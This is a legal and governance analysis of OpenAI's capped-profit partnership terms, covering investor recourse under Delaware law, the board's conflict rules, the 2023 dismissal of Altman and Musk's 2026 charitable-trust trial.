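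The notice could also have helped OpenAI recruit. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI later published, Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that to keep it, they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Once OpenAI started taking investors' money, it could reassure idealistic researchers by showing them that the investors had agreed to put the mission before profit. It displayed the purple box in an announcement that ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

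The box OpenAI displayed did not contain the donation sentence. If OpenAI had written that sentence mainly to impress recruits, it would surely have shown it to them in 2019. Recruitment better explains why OpenAI publicized the mission-first clause, and perhaps why it later posted the OpenAI Global notice on its website.

The sincere explanation fits the 2018 term sheet best. OpenAI was then a small charity with no product, and it was approaching people who already knew its founders. The explanation fits much less well in 2023, by which time Microsoft had reportedly negotiated a cap of $92 billion.

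### Who decided on payouts

OpenAI Nonprofit's board controlled the general partner, so it decided when investors and employees would get paid. Some directors could also receive payouts. OpenAI therefore let only a minority of the board hold financial stakes at one time, and barred those directors from voting on payouts and other decisions where the partners' interests might conflict with the mission.

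The board had eight members when OpenAI announced the partnership.

| Director | Position | Possible interest in a payout |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman | Chairman and chief technology officer | Employee stake |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Probably an employee stake |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No equity, by his own account |
| Reid Hoffman | Not an employee | His foundation was an investor |
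| Holden Karnofsky | Not an employee | His wife worked at OpenAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Not an employee | None known |
| Tasha McCauley | Not an employee | None known |
| Shivon Zilis | Not an employee | None known |

A minority of the eight directors is at most three. If only Brockman and Sutskever had stakes, the board was within the limit. If Hoffman's foundation also counted, three directors had stakes, which was the limit. Karnofsky is married, as Field mentions, to Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic. If she had a stake and it counted as his, four directors had stakes and the board was breaking its own rule.

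OpenAI did not define "financial stake" in the announcement, and whether the board complied depended on the definition. Under the narrowest one, six directors could have voted on a payout, including Hoffman, even when the vote was on whether to send money to his own foundation. Only Altman, D'Angelo, McCauley and Zilis could have voted under the broadest definition.

The rule also applied only to stakes that directors held at the time of the vote, so a director could have voted without a stake and received one afterwards. This was a realistic possibility because Altman had not ruled out taking equity later.

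Another difficulty was deciding which votes involved a conflict. Votes on payouts clearly did, but launching a product or signing a contract with Microsoft could also make the partners' stakes more valuable at the mission's expense. Brockman and Sutskever could rarely have voted on anything important if the board applied the rule strictly, but a loose reading would have let them vote on most decisions that determined how much money there was to pay out. OpenAI did not explain who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict, or whether directors with stakes could take part in that decision.

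The rule covered stakes "in the partnership", so a director could apparently own shares in one of OpenAI's suppliers or customers and still vote. The rule was also not necessarily permanent, since OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

In 2023, Altman described a somewhat different safeguard to the Senate, testifying that a majority of the board was independent and that independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Holding no equity is a clear test of independence but not a complete one, because a director who passed it could still have a relative on the staff, a foundation that had invested in OpenAI or a business that depended on it.

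### Why a charity needed such clauses

OpenAI Nonprofit had a tax reason to put its mission into the partnership's contract. Tax law generally treats a partnership's activities as those of its partners. If OpenAI LP had operated mainly to enrich its investors, the IRS could have concluded that the nonprofit was doing the same and revoked its tax exemption.

In 2004, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explained how a charity could avoid this. Its Revenue Ruling 2004-51, which Aprill and colleagues summarize, is about a university and an interactive video business that formed a company to train teachers. Each owned half of the company and chose three of its six directors, so the university could not outvote its partner. But the university alone approved the curriculum, training materials, instructors and standards for completing a course. The company also had to make all its contracts on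 market terms.

The IRS concluded that the training served the university's educational purpose. The venture did not endanger the university's tax exemption, and the university did not owe the tax that charities pay on income from unrelated business.

The training company was only a small part of the university's activities, whereas OpenAI LP employed most of OpenAI's staff by March 2019. The St. David's case was a closer match, since that charity had put all its hospital assets into the partnership, and the court's favourable presumption applied only if the charity kept control. An even split of board seats, like the university's, would have been much riskier for OpenAI Nonprofit.

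The mission-first clause worked much like the university's control over the curriculum. It kept the decisions most important to the charity's purpose from depending on what investors wanted. The clauses on profit and reinvestment supported it, since investors with a right to demand profits could have pushed the general partner to neglect the mission. The voting rule helped reduce a separate risk, that directors might use the charity to pay themselves. The donation sentence probably did nothing for the tax exemption, which depends on how the partnership operates, not on how investors view their investment.

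OpenAI did more than the ruling required. The ruling applies to limited liability companies taxed as partnerships. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, and the company in which Microsoft held its stake had chosen to pay tax as a corporation, which also shielded the charity from tax on unrelated business income. Aprill and colleagues, who compared the charity's precautions to wearing a "belt and suspenders", found that it still echoed the ruling when it described the partnership agreement on its 2021 tax return.

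The tax motive makes the mission-first clause somewhat weaker evidence of idealism, because any well-advised charity in the same position would have wanted a similar clause. But OpenAI also had a strong reason to keep the clause for as long as the partnership lasted, even if its leaders changed their minds about the mission.

### Merging with another project

In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave an example of how its mission could reduce or eliminate investors' returns. It said that to avoid a race in which it would be hard to prioritize safety, it was willing to merge with an organization that shared its values, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors".

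In 2019 OpenAI wrote that it was "willing" to merge and attributed this to its Charter, but the Charter contains a different promise. It states that if a safety-conscious project with similar values comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This is a commitment rather than a statement of willingness, but it applies only once another project is close to AGI, a condition the 2019 statement lacks. The Charter clause also doesn't mention investors, since OpenAI published it before the partnership existed.

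The merger statement was in a blog post, and none of the four notices mentions a merger. But the notices put the Charter's principles ahead of profit, and the Charter includes the promise to stop competing, so investors had still accepted something close to the merger statement.

OpenAI's decisions could have left investors with no returns even if they kept their stakes. For example, OpenAI could have stopped its own research and sent its staff and models to help a government project that was close to AGI. An investor with a $1 billion cap would still have had the same contract, but OpenAI LP would have had little or no income to pay her from.

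Altman seems to have thought the board could go further. In October 2022, Musk complained to him about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation. In a draft reply, which OpenAI published two years later, Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". Those words are missing from the message to Musk that Field quotes from the trial exhibits, so Altman apparently removed them before sending it.

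None of the four notices gives the board the power to cancel investors' stakes. Altman may have been loosely describing the reinvestment and mission-first clauses, which together could make a stake worthless. If he meant an actual power to cancel stakes, it must have been in a part of the investors' agreements that OpenAI has not published.

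## What could an investor have enforced in court?

An investor in OpenAI LP could probably have won in court if OpenAI had reduced her cap without consent or given her share of a payout to someone else. She almost certainly could not have forced OpenAI to make a profit, or to pay one out if it preferred to spend the money on research.

No investor is known to have sued over these terms. Because the full partnership agreement isn't public, the conclusions about OpenAI below are inferences from Delaware law and the known clauses.

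### Duties that a contract can remove

By default, the general partner of a Delaware limited partnership owes the partnership duties of loyalty and care. For example, a baker who runs a shop with two friends as limited partners cannot buy flour for it from her own mill at double the market price unless the friends sign an agreement that allows it.

Section 17-1101 of the Delaware Code (2026) permits such agreements and declares a policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". A partnership agreement may expand, restrict or eliminate fiduciary duties, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger explains in *Eliminating Fiduciary Duties and the Status of the Implied Contractual Covenant* (2012). The agreement may not eliminate the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a basic duty not to cheat the other side out of what it bargained for.

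Subsection (f), which the legal database Casemine reproduces, also lets the partners agree that nobody will be liable even for breach of contract, except for a bad-faith violation of the implied covenant. An investor could then be unable to claim damages if the general partner broke a valid promise. Depending on the agreement's wording, she might still get a court order to make the general partner keep the promise.

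It is not known how far OpenAI used this freedom to limit the general partner's duties. Delaware courts expect clear wording before they treat a duty as removed, and neither the mission-first clause nor the term sheet's warning about the directors' duties plainly removes every duty the general partner owed the partnership. The unpublished section 6.4 probably contained more on this. At a minimum, OpenAI must have restricted the duty of loyalty, because a general partner can't put the mission first and also give the partners' financial interests its undivided loyalty.

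### How courts have treated investors

Courts use the implied covenant sparingly. According to the Delaware law firm Morris James, it forbids arbitrary or unreasonable conduct that denies the other party the benefits of the bargain, but judges typically add terms only to cover developments or gaps that neither party anticipated. An investor who could have asked for a protection and didn't will usually fail to get it through the covenant.

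In *Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled by three votes to two against retired officers of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm. The firm had the right to buy back retired officers' shares at book value once they had been retired for two years. In 2008 it bought out several retirees shortly before selling its government business for $2.54 billion. They would have received roughly $60 million more if they had still held their shares at the closing. The court ruled for the company because the contract gave it this right and made no exception for a coming sale.

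Investors did better in *Dieckman v. Regency*. Regency, a pipeline partnership, merged with a company affiliated with its general partner. The partnership agreement removed fiduciary duties and shielded the merger from challenge if either an independent committee or the outside investors approved it. Both approved it, but an investor alleged that one committee member had sat on an affiliate's board until just before he joined the committee, and that the general partner had misled investors before their vote.

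The lower court dismissed *Dieckman* because it had focused "too narrowly" on the agreement's disclosure requirements, according to Delaware Litigation's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds That Implied Covenant of Good Faith* (2017). The Supreme Court revived the case, reasoning that a ban on deceiving people to win their approval was too obvious for anyone to think of writing down. Fox Rothschild's *Delaware Supreme Court Addresses the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* adds that this holds even when the agreement disclaims fiduciary duties. The court had taken a similar line in an earlier case, *Gerber*. The agreement in that case conclusively presumed that the general partner had acted in good faith, as the blog New York Business Divorce explains. The investor in *Dieckman* still lost at trial in 2021, when the court found the merger fair to the partnership.

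The closest match to OpenAI may be a more recent case, *Leo Investments Hong Kong Limited v. Tomales Bay Capital Anduril III, L.P.* (Laster, 2025), about a fund that bought shares in SpaceX. A Chinese company invested $50 million in the fund after negotiating the right to announce its investment. Press coverage of the announcement angered SpaceX, which would not let the fund buy shares while the Chinese company remained an investor. The general partner expelled the company and returned its money. The partnership agreement allowed expulsion if the general partner reasonably judged that an investor's presence was likely to cause a significant delay or materially harm the fund.

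The general partner in that case still owed full fiduciary duties, but the investor lost on almost every claim. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster held that a general partner owes its duties to the partnership and the partners as a whole, and only rarely to one investor. The fund's manager had breached a duty to be honest when speaking to an investor by misleading it about the expulsion. Laster awarded $1 because the lies had not cost the investor anything.

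An OpenAI investor would have had difficulty winning in court even if OpenAI had left the default duties in place. Unless the investor could show disloyalty, bad faith or gross negligence, the court would have asked only whether the general partner's decision was rational.

Laster also set out two rules that would have applied to OpenAI. First, an investor can sue only the parties to a contract for breaking it. An OpenAI investor could have sued OpenAI LP and its general partner, OpenAI GP, but not the directors personally. OpenAI Nonprofit may also have been a party, since it held a capped stake. Second, if one side wrote the whole agreement, courts read ambiguous wording in favour of the other side. This would have helped employees, who signed standard paperwork, more than an investor who had negotiated her own terms.

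### An investor's other rights

Delaware's partnership statute gives limited partners several more rights, mainly in its *Limited Partners* and *Dissolution* subchapters. The partners can narrow most of these rights by contract.

| Right | What the law provides | How a contract can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting records | Access to financial information, tax returns, the partnership agreement and a list of partners, for a purpose related to the investment | It can restrict what a partner may see |
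| Suing on the partnership's behalf | Allowed if the general partner refuses to sue or would probably refuse | It can remove the duties that the suit would be about |
| Creditor status | A partner can sue for a payment, like any creditor, once she has a right to it | It can let the general partner decide whether that right ever arises |
| Consent to amendments | If the agreement is silent, every partner must approve | It can allow amendments without any investor's vote |
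| Court-ordered dissolution | Possible when it is "not reasonably practicable" to carry on the business as agreed | It can define the purpose so broadly that the business can almost always go on |

The right to records would have let investors read the partnership agreement, which the public has never seen. If the general partner did not answer a written request within five business days, an investor could go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. But a general partner can withhold trade secrets and anything it believes in good faith would damage the business if disclosed. OpenAI could easily have withheld its research on those grounds. An agreement can restrict the right further, though *Is a Limited Partner’s Waiver of Their Statutory Right*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, says it is unclear whether an investor can give up the right entirely.

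When an investor sues on the partnership's behalf, any damages normally go to the partnership, so she gains only if it later distributes some of the money. OpenAI's general partner could have reinvested it instead.

Creditor status is more useful, but an investor gets it only once she is entitled to a payout. Suppose OpenAI's board approves a $600 million payout that entitles one investor to $200 million, then changes its mind before sending the money. Under the default rule in the Delaware Code's *Right to distribution* (2026), she could sue for the $200 million as a creditor. If the board had never approved the payout, she would have no debt to collect, unless the agreement required payment on a certain date or after a certain event.

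Without a court order or a special clause in the partnership agreement, investors could not have dissolved OpenAI LP by themselves. They would have needed the consent of limited partners holding more than two-thirds of the limited partners' interest in profits, and of every general partner, which gave OpenAI's general partner a veto.

From January 2023, OpenAI's main operating businesses were limited liability companies, which come under a parallel statute. *Construction and application of chapter and limited liability company agreement* sets out the same policy of freedom of contract and lets members remove fiduciary duties but not the implied covenant. Members also have similar rights to records (Delaware Code, 2023), creditor status and dissolution by a court (*Judicial dissolution*, 2026). The change of form therefore made little difference to an investor's legal position, unless OpenAI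 also changed the terms of the contract.

### If OpenAI reinvested all its profit for decades

Suppose OpenAI earns $5 billion a year for 40 years and spends it all on computers and research. An investor who put in $10 million, and whose return is capped at $1 billion, receives nothing. She could sue OpenAI LP and the general partner directly, because she is the one who has not been paid.

Her claim would be very weak. The reinvestment clause expressly allowed this, and she had been warned in the purple box that there might never be a profit, so she could hardly argue that a long wait was unforeseen. The wait alone could destroy most of her stake's value. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $1 billion paid in 40 years is worth about $22 million today.

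An investor would have a better case if OpenAI spent the money on something unrelated to research. The clause would not protect the general partner if it used the profit to buy a football club or lent the money to a director at a below-market interest rate.

The case would be harder if the general partner withheld payouts to pressure investors into selling their stakes cheaply to the nonprofit. An investor could argue that this was a bad-faith use of the clause. *Nemec* would count against her, because Booz Allen also used a contractual right to benefit one group at another's expense. But Booz Allen could use its right for any reason, whereas OpenAI's clause allowed reinvestment for research.

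An investor probably could not have persuaded a court to dissolve the partnership either. Fox Rothschild's *Involuntary Dissolution of Delaware Alternative Entities* explains that courts start with the purpose in the governing documents and ask whether the company can still achieve it. OpenAI LP existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and it would still be doing so if it spent everything on research and never paid an investor.

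An investor could have enforced yearly payments to cover taxes if OpenAI's unpublished terms required them. Many partnership agreements require such payments because partners owe income tax on their share of the partnership's taxable profit even when the partnership keeps the cash. The payments might have been small, however, since research spending reduces taxable profit.

The 2023 agreement for Aestas, the company that held employees' interests, is some evidence that OpenAI's contracts required certain payments. It refers to payments that "were required to have been made" to a departing member. If the company had failed to make one through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, it could not demand that the member give up her claim to it. The public part of the agreement doesn't show when a payment became compulsory, and investors' terms may have been different.

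### If OpenAI paid one investor above the cap

In the earlier example, two investors with caps of $1 billion and $2 billion share payouts in a ratio of one to two. If OpenAI paid out $2.4 billion and gave each of them half, each would receive $1.2 billion. The first investor should have received $800 million and the second $1.6 billion, so the first would be $200 million over her cap and the second would be $400 million short.

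The second investor would have a strong claim for breach of contract against OpenAI LP and the general partner. He would have to show that OpenAI had not followed the agreed formula and that he had lost money, but not that anyone had acted in bad faith. The clauses on mission and reinvestment would not help OpenAI much, because it had already decided to distribute this money rather than spend it on research.

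The second investor's claim would shrink if OpenAI later paid him everything up to his cap, because he would then have lost only the use of his money for a time. Total payouts would be $3.2 billion, including $200 million that the first investor had kept but that should have gone to OpenAI Nonprofit.

The nonprofit would have a good claim to the $200 million, but it controlled the general partner that made the payment. If its directors had approved the payment, they would be unlikely to sue over it. A state attorney general could act to protect the nonprofit's charitable assets, but an investor who had received everything he was owed would have little basis to sue.

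The answer depends heavily on the missing terms. The one-to-two ratio is invented for this example, and the real order of payment might have favoured the first investor. The general partner might also have had the power to raise her cap, in which case the payment would not have exceeded it. A suspicious investor could then have argued only that the general partner had misused that power, perhaps because a director had a stake in the favoured firm.

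### If OpenAI lowered a cap without consent

Suppose OpenAI becomes extremely profitable and announces that it is lowering an investor's cap from $1 billion to $200 million. She has received $100 million so far.

If the agreement contained no rule on amendments, this would be one of an investor's strongest cases, because the statute would require every partner's approval, including hers. She could sue OpenAI LP and the general partner for breach of contract, but her loss would be hard to measure because OpenAI might never pay her more than $200 million anyway. She would do better to ask the court to declare the amendment invalid. She would have to act promptly, as Delaware generally allows three years to sue over a contract.

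OpenAI LP planned to admit many investors over several years, so its agreement almost certainly had a rule on amendments. The partnership statute allows a general partner to amend the agreement without any investor's vote if the agreement gives it that power. Investors commonly insist on an exception for changes that single out one of them. OpenAI negotiated caps individually, so its first investors had the opportunity and a good reason to ask for such an exception.

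If they forgot, the implied covenant might help. An investor could argue that a power to amend obviously did not include a power to take back the return she had been promised. This resembles the reasoning in *Dieckman*, but OpenAI would cite *Nemec* and answer that she knew the general partner could amend the agreement and could have asked for protection. The outcome would be uncertain. A cut made only to enrich the nonprofit would look worse than one OpenAI applied to every investor to save the company from collapse.

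Even a right to consent might have given an investor little protection. OpenAI GP used a power of attorney to sign the Aestas agreement for employees. If it held a similar power from investors, and that power covered amendments to their caps, it could have consented for them. A merger might also have allowed the caps to be changed without an individual investor's consent, because the statute lets partnerships amend their agreements through mergers. By default, a merger needs approval from the general partner and from limited partners with more than half of the limited partners' interest in profits, so one investor could not block it.

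OpenAI could also make a cap less valuable without changing it. An agreement can allow new classes of investors who get paid before existing ones, and the statute gives existing investors no automatic right to join a new round. Microsoft's reported priority in the 2023 deal might have made an earlier investor with an unchanged cap wait much longer for her money.

### If OpenAI gave its technology to a rival for safety reasons

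If OpenAI decided that a rival was close to AGI, gave the rival its best models for free and sent its researchers to help, the partnership would lose its main assets. Because the loss would be the partnership's, an investor would normally have to sue on its behalf, arguing that the general partner had been disloyal or had wasted the partnership's property.

Under the default rules, an investor might have had a good case. The expulsion in *Leo Investments* sacrificed one investor's interests so that the others could make money. OpenAI would be sacrificing all its investors' interests for people outside the partnership, which is much harder to defend as loyalty to the partners.

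OpenAI would rely on the contract in its defence. An investor who had agreed to put the Charter before profit would struggle to argue that OpenAI had wronged her by assisting such a rival, as the Charter promised it would.

An investor's claim over the gift to a rival would be stronger if safety was not the directors' real reason for making it. A court would look at whether the rival was close to AGI, whether it cared about safety, and what the directors wrote to one another at the time. The claim would also be stronger if a director owned shares in the rival, because that director could profit from the gift.

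It would also matter who received something in return for the technology. Laster describes a 1991 decision about USACafes, a partnership that sold its assets for $72.6 million. The buyer allegedly paid another $15 million to $17 million to directors of the general partner. The court held that the directors could not use their control of the partnership's property to benefit themselves at its expense. Suppose OpenAI's rival paid nothing to OpenAI LP but gave OpenAI Nonprofit $5 billion. The charity would then have sold the partnership's technology and kept the money, bypassing the caps and the order of payment. An investor could plausibly sue, unless the agreement had removed the relevant duties. The mission-first clause might justify giving the technology away, but it doesn't obviously let the charity keep the proceeds of a sale.

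If OpenAI LP then had nothing left to do, an investor might ask a court to dissolve it and divide what remained, such as $2 billion in cash and computers. Courts have dissolved companies that could no longer do what their agreements required. OpenAI could argue that the partnership was still advancing its mission by helping the rival. In a dissolution, the partnership would by default pay its creditors first, then return the partners' contributions, then divide the rest, though OpenAI could have written a different order into the partnership agreement.

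### If OpenAI pursued profit against the mission

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI needs revenue and so releases a model that its own safety staff consider dangerous. Investors had signed a contract containing the mission-first clause, but it is less clear whether that gave them a right to enforce it.

The clause seems mainly to protect OpenAI from investors who want more money. It doesn't say that the general partner owes its duty to the limited partners, so OpenAI could have argued that the duty was owed to the nonprofit and that investors had only agreed not to interfere.

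But the nonprofit's 2021 tax return, which Aprill and colleagues quote, presented the priority of charitable purposes as a requirement of the partnership agreement. If that is correct, an investor could have asked a court to make the general partner put the mission first, since a party to a contract can generally sue if another party breaks a promise in it.

Her main difficulty would be showing harm. As Laster explains, someone who sues for breach of contract must prove an injury that calls for a remedy. If the release made OpenAI more profitable, it probably made her richer. A court is unlikely to award her damages for that, so she would have to ask for an order to stop the release. She would also have to show that the release was contrary to the mission, and a judge would be reluctant to overrule OpenAI if it replied that it needed the revenue to pursue the mission.

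Few investors would want to bring such a case. A venture capital fund answers to its own investors, who would object to its spending money on a lawsuit that would reduce its returns. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation is a more plausible plaintiff, since it might have invested partly to support the mission. Employees might also have cared enough to sue, but by 2023 they held their units through Aestas, and suing their employer would have put their jobs at risk. An investor might also object for purely financial reasons if she thought a reckless product could bankrupt the company.

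Others were therefore better placed than investors to enforce the mission. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued in its May letter that the duty was legally enforceable because the nonprofit fully controlled the business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could oversee the nonprofit's board. Aprill and colleagues thought that removed directors might also be able to sue on the charity's behalf, but found it unclear whether anyone else could. They noted that a Delaware court might, in a rare step, authorize another person to sue if nobody else came forward.

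Section 6.4 could settle much of this, depending on who may enforce the duty under it. An investor would have no claim if only the nonprofit could enforce the duty, but would have a possible, though unattractive, claim if every partner could.

### How much recourse investors really had

Together, these cases suggest that investors had agreed to a weak claim to payment but had not given up payment altogether. OpenAI had wide freedom to decide whether to make a payout, but much less freedom to decide who received the money.

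An ordinary stockholder generally can't force a profitable company to pay a dividend either. But OpenAI's investors also had no vote on who ran the company, probably needed its permission to sell, and had accepted that its directors would put a charity's mission first. They gave up far more through the combination of these terms than through the reinvestment clause alone.

Aprill and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had carefully designed its structure to give charitable purposes priority at every level. On that view, investors had very little recourse if the board put the mission first. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, agrees that OpenAI had minimized the formal ways shareholders could push it towards profit, but argues that it had guarded against the wrong people. Employees and Microsoft had large financial stakes and also supplied things OpenAI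 could not do without. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

Both views can be right, because one is mainly about legal rights and the other about bargaining power. Microsoft didn't need a right to a dividend if it could threaten to withhold computing power, although its contracts with OpenAI presumably limited when it could do so. Khosla Ventures had no comparable threat once it had invested its $50 million. Aprill and colleagues also doubted that the legal structure would be enough, and expected protecting the charity against such strong profit incentives to be "a heroic task".

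Investors could also use their bargaining power to gain a legal right. Because OpenAI needed their money, later investors reportedly gained the right to demand it back if the company missed its restructuring deadlines. A right to a fixed sum on a fixed condition is much easier to enforce than a right to a share of profits that may never exist. The first investors had no known right of this kind.

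## What happened when the terms came under pressure?

Two events put OpenAI's terms under strain. In November 2023, OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman against the wishes of investors and nearly all the staff. In spring 2026, Elon Musk took OpenAI to trial over what it had done with the charity he had helped to fund.

### The board dismisses Altman

The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid". It relied on the most basic term of the 2019 structure, under which the nonprofit ran the business and the investors had no vote on who managed it.

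On Sunday evening, OpenAI told employees that the board had hired a second interim chief executive. Just before midnight, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Greg Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory. *OpenAI’s venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that by Monday, nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. The board rehired Altman a few days after firing him.

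Meanwhile, some venture capital firms had begun to explore a lawsuit against the board. Khosla Ventures, Tiger Global, Thrive Capital, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz all had money at risk, and one of Mathews's sources believed that several firms would contribute to a suit to protect their investment. It was unclear what they would allege, and no public clause guaranteed investors that Altman would stay. Most of these firms had bought their stakes in a $300 million tender offer that April, and those stakes gave them a share of future profits but no control.

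Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, told Tong, Hu and Godoy in *OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* that investors would have a "weak case" even if they found a way to sue, because the law lets companies make decisions that backfire, including firing "visionary founders." He added that OpenAI's use of a limited liability company might have shielded the directors further. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that Delaware measures the duties of nonprofit directors by standards developed for ordinary companies, so OpenAI's board could expect the same latitude. No investor is known to have gone ahead with a suit.

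Investors could not vote the directors out either, because OpenAI's bylaws let only directors elect or remove directors (Godoy, 2023, *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*). After Altman's dismissal, the four remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever and three independent directors. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman but now said he deeply regretted it. Because one director can sue the others, he was perhaps the only person outside government who could formally challenge the decision. Nadella called for changes in how OpenAI was run but had no power to order any.

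### Why the board gave way

Unlike the investors, the staff could leave, and their threat to do so was believable because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. If they had gone to Microsoft, OpenAI Nonprofit would still have owned the general partner, but the business it controlled would have had almost no researchers. Investors other than Microsoft would have been left with capped claims on that business's profits.

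Investors had some influence over the staff, because employees were about to sell units at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Mathews reported that the sale would probably collapse without Altman. Outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value OpenAI's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. After Altman returned, the sale went through. The investors' influence came from the way OpenAI paid its staff, who could turn their units into cash only when outsiders were willing to buy, and not from any of the public terms.

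The nonprofit kept formal control through the crisis. No court overruled the board, and no investor removed a director. But most of the directors who had fired Altman left, and their replacements were mostly senior figures from government and the technology industry. Under the 2019 documents, the board did not have to take orders from investors, but it could not stop employees from quitting.

*Amoral Drift* interprets this as a victory of money over mission. It calls the employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they had both profit shares and bargaining power, and suggests that the board may have misjudged how strong they were. This account is openly speculative. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, are more cautious about motives but take a similar view of the letter, which they think "may have meant more" if the signatories had not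 stood to profit. They think the directors acted responsibly if, as it seemed, the board could no longer supervise its chief executive. One former director also defended the dismissal as an attempt to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

OpenAI denies that it has abandoned its purpose. William Savitt, who led its defence against Musk, called it a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". On this view, the staff could have signed because they thought the board was wrecking the mission. The Charter says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge to be effective, and a laboratory without its leaders would soon have fallen behind. Employees would also have lost their unvested units by moving to Microsoft, although Microsoft might have compensated them.

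It is hard to choose between these readings, because either money or belief in Altman's leadership would have led employees to want him back. Nearly everyone signed, presumably including recent hires with little to sell, which slightly favours the second reading. But those hires also had a financial motive, because they had the most units still to earn. At the least, the profit-sharing terms gave staff a strong reason to oppose the board, though they might have opposed it anyway.

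### Musk sues as a donor

Musk had given OpenAI Nonprofit about $38 million and had turned down a stake in the partnership. Because he was not a limited partner, the promises in the partnership agreement were not made to him, and he had to argue that OpenAI had misused a gift.

Musk's first suit, in early 2024, already took this approach. According to Brakman Reiser (2024), a professor at Brooklyn Law School, the suit mainly alleged that OpenAI let its assets, including Musk's donations, serve private profit instead of the charitable purposes for which it was founded. One of Musk's examples was that OpenAI charged for access to GPT-4, its leading language model at the time. On August 5, 2024, he filed the case that later reached trial.

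In that case Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) argued in an October 2025 motion that there was no such trust, that Musk had no standing, or legal right, to enforce one, and that it owed him no fiduciary duty.

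Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the case continue in January 2026, though she called the evidence about the conditions unclear. She ruled that Musk had not lost his right to sue by donating the money through an intermediary. A different rule, she wrote, would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). Musk dropped his fraud claims on the eve of trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). He kept his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

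### What Musk said OpenAI had breached

Musk argued at trial that the for-profit had grown to overshadow the charity and made its leaders rich, not that a charity could never own a business. He testified that he had supported a for-profit entity but objected to "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos.

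Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had stopped funding OpenAI when they refused him control, and that he sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI. Molo confronted Brockman with a journal entry from OpenAI's early years that described starting a for-profit and cutting Musk out as "morally bankrupt". He also argued that the events of November 2023 showed that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman. He told the jurors that OpenAI could not win unless they believed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The defence replied that the documents and the other important witnesses all supported Altman.

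The outcome of Musk's case depended on when the harm happened. According to The American Bazaar, his three claims would fail as too late only if the harm had happened before August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022 and November 14, 2021 respectively.

| Event | Date | Before all three cut-offs? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman sends Musk the term sheet | August 2018 | Yes |
| OpenAI announces the partnership and the 100x cap | March 2019 | Yes |
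| Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2019 | Yes |
| Microsoft commits another $10 billion | January 2023 | No |

Musk therefore had to accept the 2019 terms to attack the 2023 ones. That is why he testified that the capped investments of 2019 and 2021 had not been a problem, and aimed his complaint at the 2023 deal.

The term sheet was awkward for him too. It described OpenAI's plan to take investors, and he received it in 2018, although he said he had not read all of it. Soon after forming the partnership, OpenAI moved its staff and most of its intellectual property into it, years before Microsoft's $10 billion investment. If these were the Picassos in Molo's museum comparison, the comparison fits that early transfer better than the Microsoft deal.

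### The verdict

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said so much evidence supported it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

The judge was already hearing evidence, without the jury, on what Musk should receive if he won. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's $38 million in donations. That is about 35 times the most a first-round investor could have earned on the same amount, which was $3.8 billion.

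Savitt told reporters that the verdict was "not a technical decision" but a substantive one, and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be untrue. Molo replied that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". Molo was right on that point, since the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, as the Daily Journal reported. They rejected Musk's account of when the breach had occurred or when he had learned of it, but did not decide whether the capped-profit structure had betrayed the charity.

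Musk promised to appeal and called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. She had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to Fortune (2026). She had twice treated the timing as a question of fact for the jury, and appeal courts are reluctant to reopen such questions. It is unclear whether Musk has filed an appeal. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that he won an order in July 2026 that could allow the court to consider his separate antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft. Those claims concern competition between companies, so winning them would not settle what OpenAI owed the charity.

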